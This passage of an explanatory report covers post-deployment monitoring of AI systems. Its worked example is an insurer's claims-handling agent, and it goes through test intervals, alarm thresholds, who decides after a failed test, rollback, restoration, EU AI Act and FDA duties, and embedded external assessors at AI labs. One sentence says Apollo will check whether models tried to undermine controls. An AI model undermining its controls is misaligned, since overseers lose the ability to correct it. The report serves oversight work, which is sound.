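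Anthropic's change log (Anthropic, 2026) records that a round of evaluations in 2024 finished three days after the three-month limit. The company said the delay had improved the evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It has since rewritten the policy. A careful test twice a year may well be better than a hurried one every quarter, but Anthropic's reason for the change was the testers' workload, not how fast the risk changes.

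Organisations that check everyday performance tend to test more often. GitHub runs tests daily, and Netflix collects human ratings weekly. The last phase of Utah's prescription pilot requires physicians to review a small share of renewals each month. At the volumes reported for 2026, a wrong renewal could go unreviewed for weeks, or permanently if it isn't sampled. Waymo's monitoring of its cars on the road is closer to continuous. Rare events probably require continuous monitoring, because a fixed test date would usually fall on a day without an incident.

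None of these organisations shows that its stated interval works better than a longer or shorter one. Intervals of three months, six months and a year are convenient for reports and board meetings, and their popularity is not evidence that problems develop at that pace.

Rao and colleagues found the same uncertainty among practitioners. People at the NIST workshops asked what the right cadence is, whether dates or events should determine it, and whether "continuous" monitoring is really continuous. They also asked how to use results over the long term instead of reacting to one incident at a time. The reviewed literature also raises the questions of what should trigger a new evaluation and when evaluations should stop, for example when a company withdraws a model or releases a more powerful one.

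The cost calculation partly answers how often to test. It shows which figures matter and why an insurer with 100,000 claims a month should test more often than one with 1,500. The insurer should keep testing an old version for as long as it might switch back to it, because the claims will have changed since that version last ran. The hardest figure to obtain is how often the agent's performance drops and by how much. The insurer can start with a guess, then record when each real drop began, when a test detected it and when the repair took effect. After a few drops, it can replace the guess with its own data and recalculate the interval between tests.

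## What happens after a failed test

A failed test doesn't stop the claims agent, which keeps settling claims until someone decides what to do.

### Deciding before the alarm

If the insurer waits for an alarm before choosing a response, the people deciding will have reasons to dismiss the result. Engineers may want to defend a recent update, and managers may have given the reviewers other work. The easiest way to dismiss the result is to rerun the test and accept a pass. But if a test with 80% power must fail twice before anyone acts, it catches a real decline only 64% of the time, or 51% if it must fail three times.

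A better way to check a doubtful result is to combine it with the result from a second sample. Suppose the insurer tests 540 claims and raises an alarm at 23 errors. After an alarm, it could grade another 540 claims and act only if the two samples together contain at least 42 errors. This roughly halves false alarms with almost no loss in the test's ability to detect a real problem, provided the insurer sets the threshold of 42 beforehand.

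It also has to settle who decides. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a matrix that assigns each group, from leaders to end users, a level of responsibility at each stage of a system's life. The insurer could do something similar for alarms, with limits that suit its own business:

| Trigger | Action | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
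| The daily test on the live servers falls by 10 points or more | Re-run it once and, if the fall repeats, restore the last working version | Engineer on duty | 2 hours |
| The weekly chart passes its limit | Have a person approve every large claim while staff grade 540 more claims and look for the cause | Head of claims quality | 1 day to start, 7 days to finish |
| An audit shows that the agent gets more than 10% of one type of claim wrong | Have a person approve every claim of that type | Head of claims quality | 1 day |
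| A proposed update fails a test | Keep the current version | Release manager | Before release |
| A payment to a sanctioned person gets through | Stop all payments until the automatic check works | Any manager on duty | 1 hour |
| Staff confirm an overall error rate above 6%, or still have no cause after 14 days | Withdraw unattended operation | Claims director | 1 day |

The plan should also say what happens if nobody decides in time. The safest default is for the planned action to take effect automatically, so that a manager who wants to keep the agent running has to say so openly.

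### Finding the cause

Engineers should save the agent's version, prompts, outputs and grades before they repair anything, because a hurried repair can destroy the evidence of why the test failed. A score can drop because the system, the claims or the grader changed, or because the test itself was faulty.

Checking the grader takes the least effort because it doesn't require running the agent. Staff mix the stored outputs from graduation with recent ones and have the current graders mark them all. If the old outputs score lower than they did at graduation, the grader or the grading rule has changed. Staff should also read the failed cases and check the stored answers against current policy terms.

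The insurer runs the old and current versions of the system on both old and recent claims to tell a change in the system apart from a change in the claims. It blocks payments during all four runs and uses the same grader for each.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Both versions do well on old claims and badly on recent ones | The claims have changed |
| The old version does well on both sets and the current one badly on both | The system has changed |
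| Only the current version does badly, and only on recent claims | An update has damaged the handling of claims that the old set lacks |
| Both versions do well on both sets | The live service differs from the test environment, or the alarm was false |

A failed test can have several causes at once. Suppose the old version scores 97% on old claims and 95.5% on recent ones, while the current version scores 96% and 93%. The score has fallen 4 points, from 97% to 93%. The change in claims accounts for 1.5 points, the old version's drop on recent claims. The update accounts for 1 point, the gap between the two versions on old claims. The remaining 1.5 points appear only when the current version processes recent claims. With 1,000 claims in each set, that remainder has a margin of error of about 1.7 points if only one version is correct on 3% of old claims and 4.5% of recent ones. The insurer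 would need more claims to be sure the remainder was not due to chance.

### Rolling back and bringing reviewers back

Rolling back to the previous version works well when a recent update caused the problem, as OpenAI and Anthropic found with GPT-4o and Claude Code. It does little when the claims have changed, and the old version may handle recent claims even worse. The insurer should test the old version on recent claims before restoring it, unless the current version is so bad that there is no time to test.

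The old version is often unavailable because the supplier has withdrawn the model. The insurer can reduce this risk by negotiating a notice period, or by using a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) it can store itself. At the least, it should keep every output from past tests. It can then still check the grader and compare the two versions on old claims, but it can't find out how the old version would handle a new claim.

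Partial rollbacks can cause new errors. If engineers restore July's model but keep a prompt they wrote for October's model, they are using a combination nobody has tested. Restoring everything from July may be no better, because the agent would then also use July's policy terms. The insurer should record each working combination of model, prompt, tools and data, and test any other combination on the development set before using it.

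Human review is the remaining option, but the reviewers may have left. If a handler can review 40 claims a day, checking all 3,300 claims the agent settles each day takes about 83 handlers. An insurer that has kept ten can check only 12%. It can often still review one group of claims, since four or five handlers could cover all the large claims or all the electric bicycle claims. Any other claims that the insurer no longer trusts the agent to settle would have to wait, which also harms customers.

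The claims handlers who remain may be out of practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the fall. The weekly audit keeps a few claims handlers in practice, and rotating the work would do the same for more of them. The insurer can also test whether returning reviewers catch deliberately wrong settlements.

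None of these steps corrects past errors. If a fall in accuracy to 95% goes unnoticed for eight weeks, the agent makes about 3,700 extra wrong settlements among 187,000 claims. Reviewing every claim would be very expensive, but staff can review fewer if they know the cause. If the fault affects only bicycle claims, they need to reopen about 9,300 files.

### Restoring unattended operation

Passing the test it previously failed is weak evidence that an agent has been fixed. An agent whose accuracy is still 95% passes the 540-claim test about one time in five. If engineers try three repairs that do nothing and retest after each, there is a 49% chance that the agent will pass at least once. The engineers have probably also read the failed cases, and can fix those without fixing the underlying problem. Waymo's cars continued to drive past stopped school buses after the update meant to prevent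 it.

After a confirmed failure, the insurer should also reverse the presumption used in routine monitoring and treat the agent as unsound until fresh cases show otherwise. Suppose the insurer wants at most a 5% chance of restoring an agent with a 4% error rate, and an 80% chance of restoring one with a 3% error rate. It then needs about 2,170 newly graded claims.

The insurer can collect that many claims quickly, because human review supplies the right answers it has lacked since graduation. When people review every claim, one day provides enough, although a sample spread over several weeks would be more representative. Collecting enough bicycle claims alone, at about 167 a day, takes 13 days. As in an audit sample, the reviewers must settle these claims before they see the agent's answers.

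A good case for restoration would include:

- an explanation of the cause, confirmed by showing that the failure disappears with the repair and returns without it
- a pass on fresh live claims and on variants of the failed cases that the engineers have not seen
- no decline on the other test sets
- a change to the monitoring that would have caught the failure sooner.

Someone other than the engineers who made the repair should approve the return. The insurer can then reduce review in steps, for example from every claim to one in five and then to the normal audit sample. If the cause remains unknown, the insurer should keep more human review for longer, because good results may only mean that the conditions that triggered the fault have not recurred.

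### Duties in the EU and the United States

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places the main duties on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life, under a written plan and in proportion to the risks. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to monitor them according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

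Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A failed test is not itself a serious incident. Providers must report a serious incident as soon as they establish a probable link to the system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause.

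The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Under those dates, neither article binds providers yet. Medical devices that contain AI already come under separate surveillance and reporting rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the settlement of damage claims, so it probably doesn't cover the claims agent.

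In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices, including AI software that counts as a device, must generally report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days. The FDA lets manufacturers seek advance approval for future changes through a **predetermined change control plan**, which describes the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. If an update meets the plan's criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The plans are voluntary and mainly cover updates, so a manufacturer that never changes its model does not need one, even if the patient population changes.

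The FDA's work on how AI devices perform in use is less advanced. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommended that manufacturers describe their monitoring plans in some applications. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure that performance, what should trigger a response, and what the response should be. Neither document imposes requirements on manufacturers.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

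Dolin and colleagues support their case for monitoring with a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools include a post-deployment surveillance plan. The same figure appears in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, October 2024), which examined public FDA documents for 692 AI devices approved from 1995 to 2023. The documents for 9.0% of the devices, or about 62, contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

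A manufacturer may monitor its product without saying so in a public summary, and a promised study may never take place. The review also predates the FDA's final guidance on change control plans. It is good evidence that the public can seldom learn from approval documents how a device will be checked later, but it doesn't show that the other 91% go unmonitored.

### Outside assessors

Companies that develop the largest models have begun to allow outside testing. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but these take place before deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version misses risks from a company's internal use of a model and from weaknesses in the company's controls and procedures.

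On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Six AI companies had also signed a voluntary agreement, the White House accord, in September.

| Arrangement | What the assessors may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
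| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Their findings, without a veto but with redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Models, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Their findings, with possible redactions and delays |
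| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests | A report with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | General findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Not fixed by the hiring deadline | Not fixed by the hiring deadline |

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic may redact only predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.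 These terms are better than the earlier ones disclosed by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under which Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, though it did not.

OpenAI's assessors work under tighter limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can report any it refuses. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with a team of six. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish information based on conversations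 with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that under the accord, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same by 31 December, with no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Companies may therefore hire auditors before agreeing on the standards to audit.

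The published terms of the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements do not include regular re-testing of systems that customers run. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use. Apollo will monitor models after deployment by checking whether they tried to undermine controls, but only in use inside OpenAI. The accord's auditors might examine released models, depending on their contracts, but they would be unlikely to test the claims insurer's prompts, tools and policy terms. The insurer would still need its own tests.

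### Whether monitoring should be mandatory

The first argument for a legal duty is that an organisation saves money by not looking for errors, while customers or patients bear much of the harm. Dolin and colleagues describe current monitoring of clinical AI as manual, sporadic and reactive, and warn that serious harm may occur before clinicians notice a decline in performance. Patients can't easily check a risk score. A duty that applied to every organisation would also stop careful ones from being undercut by competitors that don't spend money on checking.

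Opponents can point out that there is no agreed way to do it. Rao and colleagues call best practices, validated methods and even common terminology "nascent". They also report that organisations struggle to hire suitable staff and that companies share too little information about data, model components and incidents. So a deployer may have a duty to explain a decline but no access to the model that caused it. The burden is heaviest for small organisations. A firm with 1,500 claims a month would have to grade more than a third of them for a single 540-claim test.

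Dolin and colleagues propose statistical tests as the solution, but they leave out language models and list the shortage of right answers as an open problem. Kim and colleagues offer a broader method that examines an organisation's procedures as well as its results. They have tried it on two systems and interviewed six experts, which is encouraging but not enough to base a law on. They also note that audits rarely lead to accountability, so requiring organisations to test their systems would achieve little unless they also had to act on the results.

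Without agreed methods, regulators have good reason not to prescribe one test or interval for every system, but much less reason to require nothing. An organisation can name who may stop a system, keep old versions and outputs, and report serious harm without waiting for better statistics. Article 72 allows for this because it ties monitoring to each system's risks. But a provider could satisfy a flexible rule with a plan that would miss most declines in performance. Regulators could guard against this by asking each provider how small a decline its tests can detect, how long detection takes, and how many people the system would harm in the meantime.
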